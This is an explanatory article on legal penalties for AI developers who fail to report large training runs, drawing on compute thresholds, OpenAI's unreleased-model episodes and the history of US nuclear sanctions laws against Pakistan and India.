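# Legal penalties for undisclosed capability development in AI training

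## What a conditional penalty consists of

A conditional penalty is a sanction that legislators write into law in advance and that applies once an official finds that a stated event has occurred. Examples include late-filing charges and the American laws that cut off aid to a country that tests a nuclear weapon. In the past few years, legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write such penalties for companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The penalties discussed here apply when a company trains a powerful model and does not file a required report about it with the relevant authority.

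A government can set a penalty in advance, or wait until something goes wrong and then design a sanction for the offender. Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes the two approaches in American nuclear policy. Congress, the president and the United Nations Security Council wrote measures aimed specifically at Iran, Iraq and North Korea, while "generic" statutes apply to any country that does certain things. A generic penalty lets a government or a company work out the consequences of a breach before committing one. It also makes favouritism harder to hide, since officials who want to spare a friend must use a legal power to do it. Generic penalties are rigid, though, because legislators cannot foresee every case, and a sum that would ruin one offender may be trivial to another.

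### The six parts

A conditional penalty has six parts, which a late tax return can illustrate. Suppose a country requires its residents to file by 31 January.

- *Duty*: the conduct that the law requires. Every resident must file a return by 31 January.
- *Trigger*: the event that the law names as the ground for the penalty. The deadline passes and the tax office has no return from one resident.
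- *Determination*: the formal official finding that the trigger has occurred. An officer checks the register and sends her a notice of the missed deadline.
- *Consequence*: the sanction itself. She owes 100 dollars, and 10 more for each further day.
- *Waiver*: a legal power to set the penalty aside although the trigger has occurred. The office may cancel the charge if she spent January in hospital.
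- *Termination*: the condition that ends the penalty. The daily charge stops when her return arrives.

A person can break a duty without triggering the penalty. A resident who files on time but hides half her income has broken a duty to file honestly, but if the statute names only lateness as its trigger, she owes nothing under it. The trigger can also occur without a determination, and there is no penalty until an official makes one. For late tax returns the interval is short, because the tax office has a list of residents and knows the filing deadline. An authority has no such list for training runs it has never heard of.

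Some laws reverse the usual order with a certification requirement, under which the penalty applies unless an official certifies that the trigger has not occurred. Doubt or delay then counts against the target instead of in its favour.

### Companies and states

A regulator or court can fine a company that operates in its country, and can seize the company's property if it does not pay. A foreign state is not subject to such a court, and another government can usually do little more than withhold things it controls. In the American nuclear laws these are mainly aid, arms sales, export licences and credit, so the penalty's effect depends on how much the target needs them.

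Anyone who sets a conditional penalty has to settle what the target owes, which event triggers the penalty, who declares that the event has occurred, what consequence follows, who may forgive the breach and what ends the penalty. These six parts apply whether the target is a software company or a nuclear-armed state, but the actors and their instruments differ.

| Part | A company under domestic law | A state under foreign-policy sanctions |
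|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report any training run above a set size | Keep a treaty promise, such as leaving nuclear material open to inspection |
| Trigger | The deadline passes without a report | The state withdraws material from inspection |
| Determination | A regulator or a court | The president, under most of the American laws |
| Consequence | A fine or an order | Loss of aid, arms sales or credit |
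| Waiver | The regulator cancels the fine on a stated ground | The president sets the sanction aside, where the law allows it |
| Termination | The company reports and pays | The state returns to compliance, or legislators lift the sanction |

American nuclear policy already covers both countries and individual people or entities. In addition to the statutes on countries, Highsmith describes an executive order that lets the secretaries of state and the treasury sanction any person or entity that contributes to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The order does not apply to a government as a whole, and the secretaries may choose not to act. The statutes, by contrast, require the president to make a determination once reliable information points to a triggering event.

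### How to measure a training run

An AI model of the kind these laws cover consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous and varied body of data. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks and reinforcement learning. Wei, a researcher who had trained such a model, told Scientific American that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour until the model is more likely to behave well.

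Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. On that comparison, a chip's operations per second are its speed. A third measure, the H100-equivalent, describes the total computing power of a stock of chips. Companies own chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert a stock into the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, that would have the same computing power. For example, a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100s.

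A short calculation shows how the three measures are related. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format developers commonly use for training. At that speed, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take one chip 3 × 10^11 seconds, or about 3.5 million chip-days, so some 35,000 H100s could finish it in 100 days. Chips in real training runs fall well short of full speed. At a third of full speed, the run would need about 104,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days.

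A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Existing laws use thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer under a given law is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that law's threshold. Compute appeals to legislators because, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a developer cannot do without it, can estimate it before training starts, and can be held to the figure afterwards. The cost of a run above the threshold also keeps universities and small firms out of the law's reach.

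Compute is still only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what legislators care about. A model's error rate on test data falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the choice of test score. The article argues that an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since an answer to a sum is right or wrong.

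A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that had once taken 10^26, and the training run would fall below both thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* therefore treats a threshold as a filter for picking out models for closer scrutiny, to be used with some means of updating it.

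There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts work such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on post-training would fall below a threshold of 10^26 on the narrow count and above it on the broad one. The article describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, which would make such cases rare. This may be out of date, since *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes "big bets" on reinforcement learning as well as on pre-training.

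### Models that the public has not seen

After training a model, a company chooses when to release it and can use it extensively in the meantime. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, presented results on open mathematical problems from what the company called an internal frontier model, which it was still working to release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI did not give a release date.

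According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company set the model to work on several famous unsolved problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them and noticing a "step change in performance" in the model. It announced a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid motion, on 8 September. So the company was using the model at least five weeks before its October release.

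That use was heavy. In the September effort alone, the model's agents, which are copies of it working on their own over many steps, sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments such models write in. Willison estimated that this output would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, the best model OpenAI was then selling. A developer may therefore be using an unreleased model on a scale that few customers could afford.

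The mathematical results call for some caution. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release over a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. For disclosure law, the company's choice of which facts to publish matters much more than these errors. OpenAI's statement says that an average result took compute equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, but gives no figure for the compute used to train the model, which is the quantity a threshold law depends on. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the model's existence, and nothing in the episode suggests that it failed to make a required report.

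Developers have several reasons to wait. They test a model while they are still building it, and the tests can produce useful results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* traces a disproof, published in May 2026, of a well-known geometrical conjecture to the evaluation of an unreleased model. Tests can also reveal dangers. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that internal testing of Astra led OpenAI to add safeguards before its release. A developer may also want to use the model for its own research, or to keep rivals from learning how far it has progressed.

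The public tends to learn about this period when it ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has a section on internal deployment and is dated 3 September, the day of the release. A company that makes an early announcement can still withhold the evidence. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another famous problem, in the mathematics of particle physics, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

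The dates above establish a gap of only five weeks. Better evidence of a gap of months comes from inside the industry, in a post Willison also reproduced about an earlier OpenAI model, the one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's writer said that people at a frontier laboratory usually know where capabilities stand "months before anyone else", but that this result was new even to many of OpenAI's own researchers. The lag therefore varies, and outsiders learn its length only if the company tells them.

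### An invented case

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion completes a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses the model internally for 180 days and reports nothing to anyone.

The run is thirty times the size of a 10^25 threshold and three times that of a 10^26 one, so no dispute about how to count compute can bring it below either. The facts don't cover what the model can do or whether it has harmed anyone, so any penalty has to rest on the company's failure to disclose the run. It is less clear when the offence began. A law might set the trigger at the start of training, the crossing of the threshold, the end of the run, the first internal use, or a reporting deadline some days after one of these. If the run took 100 days, then by the end of the scenario the breach could have lasted 280 days counting from the start of training, 180 counting from the end of the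 run, or less with a later trigger. The size of the fine also depends on what the law bases it on. One per cent of the company's annual turnover is 200 million dollars, while its turnover over the 180 days is nearly 10 billion.

Nuclear sanctions laws are the main precedent for penalizing undisclosed capability development. Since 1976, American legislators have used them to set penalties in advance for work that a government has strong reasons to hide and that is dangerous before anyone uses the product. These laws have also been in force long enough to show whom presidents punished and whom they spared, which is not yet true of any AI law. The biggest difference is that fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, is scarce and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can count it, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights like any other computer file.

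## Choosing the trigger in US nuclear sanctions laws

A government that wants a nuclear weapon has to work through several stages, and legislators can attach a penalty to any of them. It first needs fissile material, which it can get by enriching uranium to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. It then has to design a device and make the parts, and most governments that have got this far have also tested one. Between 1976 and 1994 Congress attached penalties to nearly all of these stages, in amendments usually known by their sponsors' names. The stage it chose for each penalty determined how early the penalty could apply and how easy the offence was to prove.

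### Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology

The U.S. Congress passed the Symington Amendment in June 1976 as section 669 of the Foreign Assistance Act, the main statute on American aid. Its trigger was a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing equipment, materials or technology from one country to another. Both the supplier and the recipient lost economic aid, military aid and training, and military credits. They could avoid the penalty if, before delivery, they agreed to put the equipment under multilateral management "when available" and the recipient agreed to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on the new equipment and on all the nuclear fuel and facilities in the country. Under these safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

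The *International Security Assistance Act of 1977* left enrichment under the Symington Amendment and moved reprocessing to a new section 670, the Glenn Amendment, which also covered nuclear explosions. The reprocessing rule, now in the U.S. Code as *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, has no exemption for safeguarded equipment and exempts only technology for international research into alternatives to pure plutonium reprocessing. A country can therefore import an enrichment plant under full inspection and keep its aid, but it loses that aid if it imports a reprocessing plant on the same terms. The rules may differ because low-enriched uranium, which fuels ordinary power reactors, can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, while separated plutonium needs no such step.

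The waivers differ too. To continue aid after an enrichment transfer, the president must certify that a cut-off would have "a serious adverse effect on vital United States interests" and must have reliable assurances that the country will not acquire nuclear weapons or help others to do so. After a reprocessing transfer, he needs no assurances but must certify each fiscal year that ending the aid would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence.

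Congress can overturn either certificate, but not easily. In 1976 a waiver could not take effect until at least 30 days after the president issued it. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, a waiver now takes effect on the day Congress receives it. Congress then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president may veto. In December 1981, Congress added a much easier waiver of the enrichment rule for Pakistan alone, which requires only that the president find aid to be in the national interest.

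The Solarz Amendment of 1985 cuts off aid to a non-nuclear-weapon state that illegally exports, or tries to export, from the United States material, equipment or technology that would contribute significantly to its ability to make a nuclear explosive. The president must also determine that the country meant to use the goods for that purpose. Goods smuggled out of Germany don't count, but an export by a private agent acting on the country's behalf or in its interests does. The waiver is the same as for reprocessing.

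### Explosions, devices and designs

In 1994 Congress passed the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act, which repealed sections 669 and 670 and re-enacted them as sections 101 and 102 of the Arms Export Control Act. Section 102(b), the part of the Glenn Amendment that deals with bombs themselves, came out of the move much stronger. It has four triggers:

- a country transfers a nuclear explosive device to a non-nuclear-weapon state;
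- a non-nuclear-weapon state receives or detonates a device;
- a country transfers design information or a component that the president determines to be important to making a device, knowing that the recipient intends it for that use;
- a non-nuclear-weapon state seeks and receives such information or such a component.

A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the five that had can test without triggering the penalty. *Nuclear Sanctions*, a legal analysis for the Congressional Research Service (Grimmett, 2001), explains that a nuclear explosive device is any device, "whether assembled or disassembled", designed to release more energy from nuclear material than a pound of TNT would.

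Once the president determines that one of these events has occurred, the United States government must take seven steps against the country:

1. End foreign aid, except humanitarian assistance, food and other farm goods.
2. End government sales of arms and military services, and end licences for the export of anything on the Munitions List, the official catalogue of military goods.
3. End all foreign military financing.
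4. Refuse credit, guarantees and other financial assistance from any government agency. Exceptions cover transactions reported to Congress under the intelligence laws, medicines and medical equipment, humanitarian aid, and Department of Agriculture support for food purchases.
5. Oppose loans and technical assistance from international institutions such as the World Bank.
6. Forbid American banks to lend to the country's government, except for food and farm goods, including fertiliser.
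7. Prohibit exports of specific goods and technology, other than food and farm goods, again with an exception for intelligence transactions.

Congress later added several of the exceptions, including those for medicines, fertiliser and farm credit, in July 1998, two months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The legal basis for the seventh step is now weak, because the text still relies on a power to control exports that Congress repealed in August 2018.

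Senator John Glenn argued in 1993 that threats to withhold aid were losing their force as aid budgets shrank, so the list reaches well beyond aid. Rydell (1999), who helped Glenn draft the 1994 Act, recounts this history in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth*.

The president cannot on his own waive the penalty for a detonation, or for the transfer or receipt of a complete device. He can delay it once, for up to 30 days, by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. The 30 days exclude longer adjournments of Congress, so the delay can last more than a calendar month. A delay also lets the Senate use an expedited procedure to consider a joint resolution authorizing a waiver. If Congress passes one, he may waive any of the seven sanctions on the same grounds as for a reprocessing transfer.

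The waiver for designs and components is simple. Sanctions begin 30 days after the president reports to Congress, unless he certifies that they would have a serious adverse effect on vital American interests.

The 1977 text let the president waive the penalty for a nuclear explosion on grounds of national interest. In 1981, when the Reagan administration planned to resume aid to Pakistan, the Senate voted 51 to 45 for Glenn's proposal to make the penalty mandatory for India and Pakistan. It then extended the mandatory penalty to every country. Glenn said that if Congress could not draw the line at a nuclear explosion, it could not draw it anywhere.

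His first draft of the later Act would have denied a waiver for bomb parts and designs too. The administration of George H. W. Bush objected, and in 1992 the two sides agreed on two classes of parts. Parts that the supplier knew were necessary to complete a device would count as a device, with no waiver, while other important parts would be eligible for a waiver. The Act that Congress passed in 1994 has only the second class, although the words "assembled or disassembled" may still cover a full set of parts.

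Section 102(b) has no termination clause. Grimmett contrasts it with the same Act's section on people who finance proliferation, under which sanctions stay in place for 12 months and then end if the president makes certain determinations. Under section 102(b), a country that has tested a bomb can do nothing to end its penalty, so relief depends on a new law.

### Four kinds of trigger

Four kinds of event trigger US nuclear sanctions laws: a transfer, a breach of safeguards, possession and a detonation. They differ in how early they come in a weapons programme and in how easily outsiders can see them.

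A transfer is the earliest trigger. A country that buys enrichment technology may be years from a weapon, so a penalty at this point can still affect its plans. Transfers also leave records, because equipment has to cross borders and someone has to pay for it. But they can be hard to identify, since buyers disguise their purchases and many of the goods have civilian uses. The Solarz Amendment avoids some of this difficulty because the offence takes place in the United States, where American investigators have jurisdiction.

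Designs are much harder to trace than machinery. Rydell cites a 1984 *Washington Post* report that American officials had "some evidence" that China had given Pakistan a bomb design the year before. Anyone applying section 102(b) to such a case would have to establish that the design was transferred, that it was important and that the supplier knew what it was for.

Highsmith describes a separate group of laws that penalize breaches of safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state that materially violates, abrogates or terminates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA can lose foreign aid, Export-Import Bank credit, American nuclear exports and, under a provision of the 1994 Act, government arms sales. The president can waive the first three penalties but not the last. A state triggers these penalties as soon as it removes nuclear material from inspection, perhaps before it has made any part of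 a weapon. Such a breach is also fairly visible, because inspectors are already on site with an inventory to check. A state triggers much the same penalties even if it leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly, on three months' notice.

Safeguards have two gaps, however. Highsmith points out that a state can enrich uranium to weapons grade under inspection without violating them. Inspectors can also check only the sites they know of. Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities but still ran a large weapons programme, which came to light only after its defeat in Kuwait in 1991.

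Possession comes late and is the hardest of the four to establish, because a finished weapon can sit in a guarded building with no outward sign that it exists. It is also hard to define. The Pressler Amendment of 1985, discussed below, makes military aid to Pakistan depend on whether the country possesses a nuclear explosive device, a term that American law did not define until 1994. According to Rydell, Pakistani officials tried almost from the start to distinguish between owning the parts of a bomb and owning a bomb.

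Detonation is the easiest trigger to detect. India announced its tests of May 1998 on the day it carried them out, and seismometers in other countries pick up any sizeable underground explosion. But detonation is also the last step, and by then the government has a working weapon. A penalty for detonation can only discourage the test beforehand or punish the country afterwards.

AI developers pass through comparable stages. Buying a large stock of chips resembles a transfer, and publicly releasing a model resembles a test, because everyone can see it and the model already exists. The hypothetical developer that used a large model internally for 180 days would correspond to a state possessing a weapon, and a penalty for its missing report would resemble one for a breach of safeguards. A reporting duty can apply before training starts, but it has the same weakness that Iraq exposed in inspections.

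### Whether the president has to make a finding

Sections 101 and 102 impose no sanctions until "the President determines" that the trigger has occurred. Highsmith, drawing on 28 years of work on non-proliferation law at the State Department, believes that reliable information obliges the President to make that finding. This is a sensible reading of what Congress wanted, because a mandatory sanction has little effect if the President can avoid imposing it by making no finding.

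The wording gives his view less support. In section 102(b), "shall" applies to what the president does after he determines that, say, a country has tested a bomb. He must then report to Congress and impose the sanctions "forthwith". The section doesn't require him to open an inquiry, and it doesn't set a deadline for finishing one or specify how strong the evidence must be. The phrase "reliable information" is Highsmith's and appears in neither section.

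The 1976 statute that contained the Symington Amendment also set a stricter rule for countries that misuse American weapons. The president had to report promptly once he received information that a violation *may* have occurred, and Congress could make the finding itself by joint resolution. The original Symington text barred aid to any country that delivered or received the technology, without mentioning a presidential determination. Under the 1994 version, the ban applies only once the president finds that a transfer occurred.

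Highsmith also reports that when a country receives no American aid, so that a cut-off would have little effect, presidents often "deem" the sanctions to apply without making a determination. This sensibly saves effort, but it fits poorly with a strict duty and leaves no formal finding that the country broke the rules.

The president has less freedom once he has made the finding. Grimmett notes that his power to give aid and license arms comes from statute, so he cannot use his general authority over foreign affairs to continue what Congress has forbidden. He also cannot waive the penalty for a detonation, because Congress removed that waiver in 1981. A president who wants to protect an ally therefore has a strong reason to avoid making the finding, and harsher penalties strengthen that reason. Removing the waiver thus made his discretion over the finding more important.

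The closest precedent on whether a court could force the president to trigger sanctions is *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986). American law cut the fishing rights of any country that the secretary of commerce certified as undermining the international whaling convention. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the secretary could decline to certify Japan although its whalers had exceeded international quotas. The majority reasoned that Congress had left the secretary to judge whether the excess undermined the convention.

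Deciding whether a nuclear explosion occurred takes much less judgment than deciding whether a smuggled component was important, so a plaintiff would have a better case over an explosion. But section 102(b) makes the president's determinations harder to challenge by forbidding him to delegate them, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the general statute on challenges to federal agencies does not cover the president's own decisions.

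Congress can also demand explanations, refuse to fund the aid in question, or pass a new law that names the country, though it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses if the president vetoes that law. Highsmith is probably right that the president has a duty, in the sense that ignoring clear evidence would defy the purpose of the statute, but nobody outside the White House has a reliable way to enforce it. This matters a great deal when the evidence is a classified report about a shipment, but hardly at all after a public test, when a president who claimed not to know would look absurd.

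### Reversing the default

The Pressler Amendment deals with this problem by making the penalty apply if the president does nothing. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, forbids military aid and military sales to Pakistan unless the president certifies in writing, during the fiscal year concerned, that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the proposed American aid will significantly reduce the risk that it will possess one. The amendment also covered most economic aid until Congress narrowed it in 1996.

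Suppose the president's advisers think there is about an even chance that Pakistan has a bomb. Under a law that requires a determination, such as the Symington Amendment, he can say that the evidence is inconclusive, and aid continues. Under the Pressler Amendment, an inconclusive answer stops the aid. To continue it, he has to send Congress a signed statement he does not fully believe, and do so again the following year.

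A certification requirement still depends on the signer's honesty and on how the requirement is worded. A president who reads "possess" narrowly can honestly certify that a country with all the parts of a bomb does not possess a device. The second half of the certificate is a prediction about the effect of aid, which nobody can check when the president signs. The method also works only if the government regularly grants a benefit that it can withhold when the certificate does not arrive. And it can be unfair to an innocent country, which may be unable to prove that it has no hidden weapon.

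Congress has used the same idea in other forms. A rule on arms sales, also from the 1976 statute, covered foreign governments that excluded Americans from such deals because of race, religion, national origin or sex. A congressional committee could ask the president for a statement on such a case, and if he failed to send it within 60 days, the sale stopped until he did, so no court was needed to make him answer. For fiscal years 2012 to 2014, the U.S. Code barred new sales of major defence equipment to Pakistan until the secretary of state certified, among other things, that it was still helping to dismantle nuclear supply networks.

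A legislature could adapt the 60-day rule to AI. If a regulator received credible evidence of an undeclared training run and made no finding within a set period, the developer's licence to import or operate more chips would be suspended until the regulator made one. Delay would then hurt the developer, giving it a strong reason to supply whatever the regulator needed to decide.

The table below sets out the general rules. It leaves out the waivers that Congress later passed for particular countries, including an indefinite one for India and Pakistan in 1999, which Hathaway lists alongside the original amendments in *Confrontation and Retreat*.

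| Law | Trigger | Who makes the finding | If nobody makes a finding | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symington Amendment (1976), now section 101 | Transfer of enrichment technology without the required safeguards | President | Aid continues | Yes, with proof of vital interests and assurances from the country |
| Glenn Amendment (1977), now section 102(a) | Transfer of reprocessing technology | President | Aid continues | Yes, for each fiscal year |
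| Solarz Amendment (1985), section 102(a) | Illegal export from the United States, or an attempt, for use in a bomb | President | Aid continues | Yes, for each fiscal year |
| Glenn Amendment as strengthened in 1994, section 102(b) | Detonation, or transfer or receipt of a device | President, who may not delegate | Aid, arms sales and credit continue | None, unless Congress passes a joint resolution |
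| The same section | Transfer or receipt of an important design or component | President, who may not delegate | Aid, arms sales and credit continue | Yes, on grounds of vital interests |
| Pressler Amendment (1985), section 620E(e) | Possession of a device by Pakistan | President, by yearly certificate | Military aid and sales stop | None in the section |
| Foreign aid and nuclear export rules | Breach of safeguards | President | Aid and exports continue | Yes |
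| Export-Import Bank rule | Breach of safeguards, or detonation | Secretary of state | Credit continues | Yes, by the president in the national interest |
| Arms transfer rule (1994) | Material breach of non-proliferation commitments to the United States | President | Government arms sales continue | None |

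## Who makes the finding, and how four countries were treated

Most American nuclear sanctions laws take effect only when the president makes a finding, and presidents have made findings about some countries and avoided making them about others. Pakistan lost its aid in 1979, regained it in 1981 and lost it again in 1990. India and Pakistan came under heavy sanctions within days of testing bombs in May 1998, and Congress began to lift them two months later. No president has made a finding about Israel. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's governing board decided within three months not to refer the case to the UN Security Council.

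One possible explanation is visibility. A president can hardly ignore a publicly known explosion, but if the evidence is secret, no penalty applies unless he chooses to make a finding. Another is that Washington, for strategic reasons, spared the countries whose help it wanted and punished the others. Both explanations fit many of the episodes, so the most useful episodes are those where the two predict different results.

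### Pakistan

Pakistan's enrichment programme grew out of blueprints stolen by the engineer A. Q. Khan, according to *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American documents. The blueprints were for a plant of gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate out the uranium-235. By January 1979, officials in Washington believed that Pakistan was secretly building facilities that could give it a nuclear explosive within two to four years. Pakistan was buying some of the equipment abroad, which raised a serious question under the Symington Amendment, the 1976 law on enrichment transfers.

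The officials did not want to apply that law. Their analysis was not conclusive, and they agreed that ending aid would complicate the American position around the Persian Gulf, where the Iranian monarchy was collapsing. They also doubted that ending aid would stop the programme. Jimmy Carter's administration nevertheless invoked the amendment in April 1979 and ended all aid except food aid. Smith (1979), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from Gerard Smith*, forwarded an embassy telegram about American political leaders' growing opposition to the decision.

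After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Ronald Reagan's administration offered Pakistan about $3.2 billion over six years. Congress made this possible in December 1981 by passing the special waiver of the enrichment rule, and renewed the waiver when it ran out in 1987. Legislators voted for the waiver in public, knowing that Pakistan had not given up its enrichment plant.

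The evidence about weapons, unlike the evidence about enrichment, stayed secret. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, American intelligence noticed an increase in covert Pakistani attempts to buy weapons-related technology. Publicity could have put the aid at risk. In July 1982, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet the Pakistani ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, in secret. Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the purchases. According to declassified documents quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he later reported that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

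From 1985, the Pressler Amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan did so for the rest of his term, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and George H. W. Bush did so in 1989.

The events of 1987 show how much a president could know and still sign the finding. In July, American authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who had been trying to export a special steel used in centrifuges. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, argued in *The Pakistani Procurement Cases* (1987) that Pakistan had already crossed the American "red line" on uranium enrichment. He believed the president would lose more credibility unless he cut off aid under the Solarz Amendment, the law on illegal exports from the United States.

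The secretary of state, George Shultz, disagreed. Adelman (1987) told the president in November, in *Certification on Pakistan*, that Shultz had recommended that Washington "now certify" that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear device". Reagan signed the certificate in December, the same month a jury convicted Pervez. By then it was hard to argue that Pervez had acted without government backing. Abramowitz (1987), the State Department's head of intelligence, concluded in the memorandum *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment* that the buying network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

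Reagan invoked and then waived the Solarz Amendment in the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 88-5 of January 15, 1988* (1988). Within about a month, he had declared both that Pakistan did not have a bomb and that it had tried to smuggle out goods for making one. Both statements could be true because the certificate concerned possession and the Solarz finding concerned procurement. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) concludes from the internal papers that the White House put the Afghan war ahead of enforcing U.S. non-proliferation laws.

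The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, so he did not sign the certificate. Most American aid stopped, as did the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already bought. Hathaway reports that Bill Clinton agreed to settle the matter only after the 1998 tests, with $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods.

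Even then the State Department did not apply the penalty in full. It continued to license private American companies to sell military goods such as spare parts to Pakistan. In 1992 the department argued that the Pressler Amendment covered aid and sales by the government, not commercial exports that the government licensed. Senator Larry Pressler, the amendment's sponsor, rejected that reading. His argument was stronger, because the text forbade sales of military equipment to Pakistan under the authority of any Act, and an arms exporter needs a licence under the Arms Export Control Act. But no court ruled on the question. When Congress rewrote the sanctions for nuclear tests in 1994, it listed export licences separately from government sales, so the department's argument would not work after a test.

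### India

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. No US law required a penalty at the time, and the US reaction was mild. The sanctions laws that Congress began to pass in 1976 did not apply to the 1974 test.

On 11 May 1998, India announced three underground tests, and two days later it announced two more. Clinton signed the finding on 13 May. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth two days later, and Clinton signed an identical finding about Pakistan on 30 May. He chose not to use the 30-day delay in either case, and so gave up the fast-track route to a waiver. Grimmett notes that no president had used the provision before.

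Officials still had considerable choice in how to carry out the sanctions. They had no regulations to follow and took until 18 June to announce a full plan. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, ended new business in both countries but let through transactions it had already approved. The law also required the United States to oppose international loans to them. When the International Monetary Fund negotiated a loan to Pakistan, the administration decided to abstain from the vote and argued that this met its legal duty. This narrow reading of "oppose" allowed the loan, as a narrow reading of "sold" had allowed the spare parts.

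Congress then softened the sanctions to help American wheat farmers. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and planned a mid-July auction that farmers could not enter without government export credit. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credit, and the bill became law on 14 July, the day before bidding closed for 365,000 tonnes. Hathaway found almost no mention of non-proliferation in the House debate.

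The wider waivers, known as the Brownback amendments after Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas, followed quickly:

- In July 1998 the Senate voted to let the president waive most of the economic sanctions for one year, along with parts of the older Symington and Pressler penalties. This became law in October, and Clinton used it on 1 December to restore export credit and military training.
- In October 1999 Congress gave the president a permanent power to waive all of these sanctions for India and Pakistan, including those on arms. Clinton used it on 27 October for particular programmes and transactions.
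- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush waived everything that remained under the nuclear sanctions laws for both countries.

Senator Glenn blocked an early version of the waiver by threatening to filibuster it. When the Senate passed Brownback's version, Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight. Congress passed the 1999 waiver in the week of a military coup in Pakistan, and only one member questioned it on the floor because of the coup.

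Strategic need explains only part of this. Before September 2001 the United States did not urgently need either country's help, yet Congress had already dismantled most of the penalty. Hathaway attributes much of the change to domestic interests. The number of Indian-Americans rose from 387,000 in 1980 to 1,215,000 in 1997, many of them were wealthy political donors, and 115 members of the House had joined a caucus devoted to India by mid-1999. American companies also wanted access to the Indian market. Some senators also objected on principle. Richard Lugar pointed out that the threat of sanctions had deterred neither country, and he feared that sanctions would destabilize Pakistan, which now had nuclear weapons.

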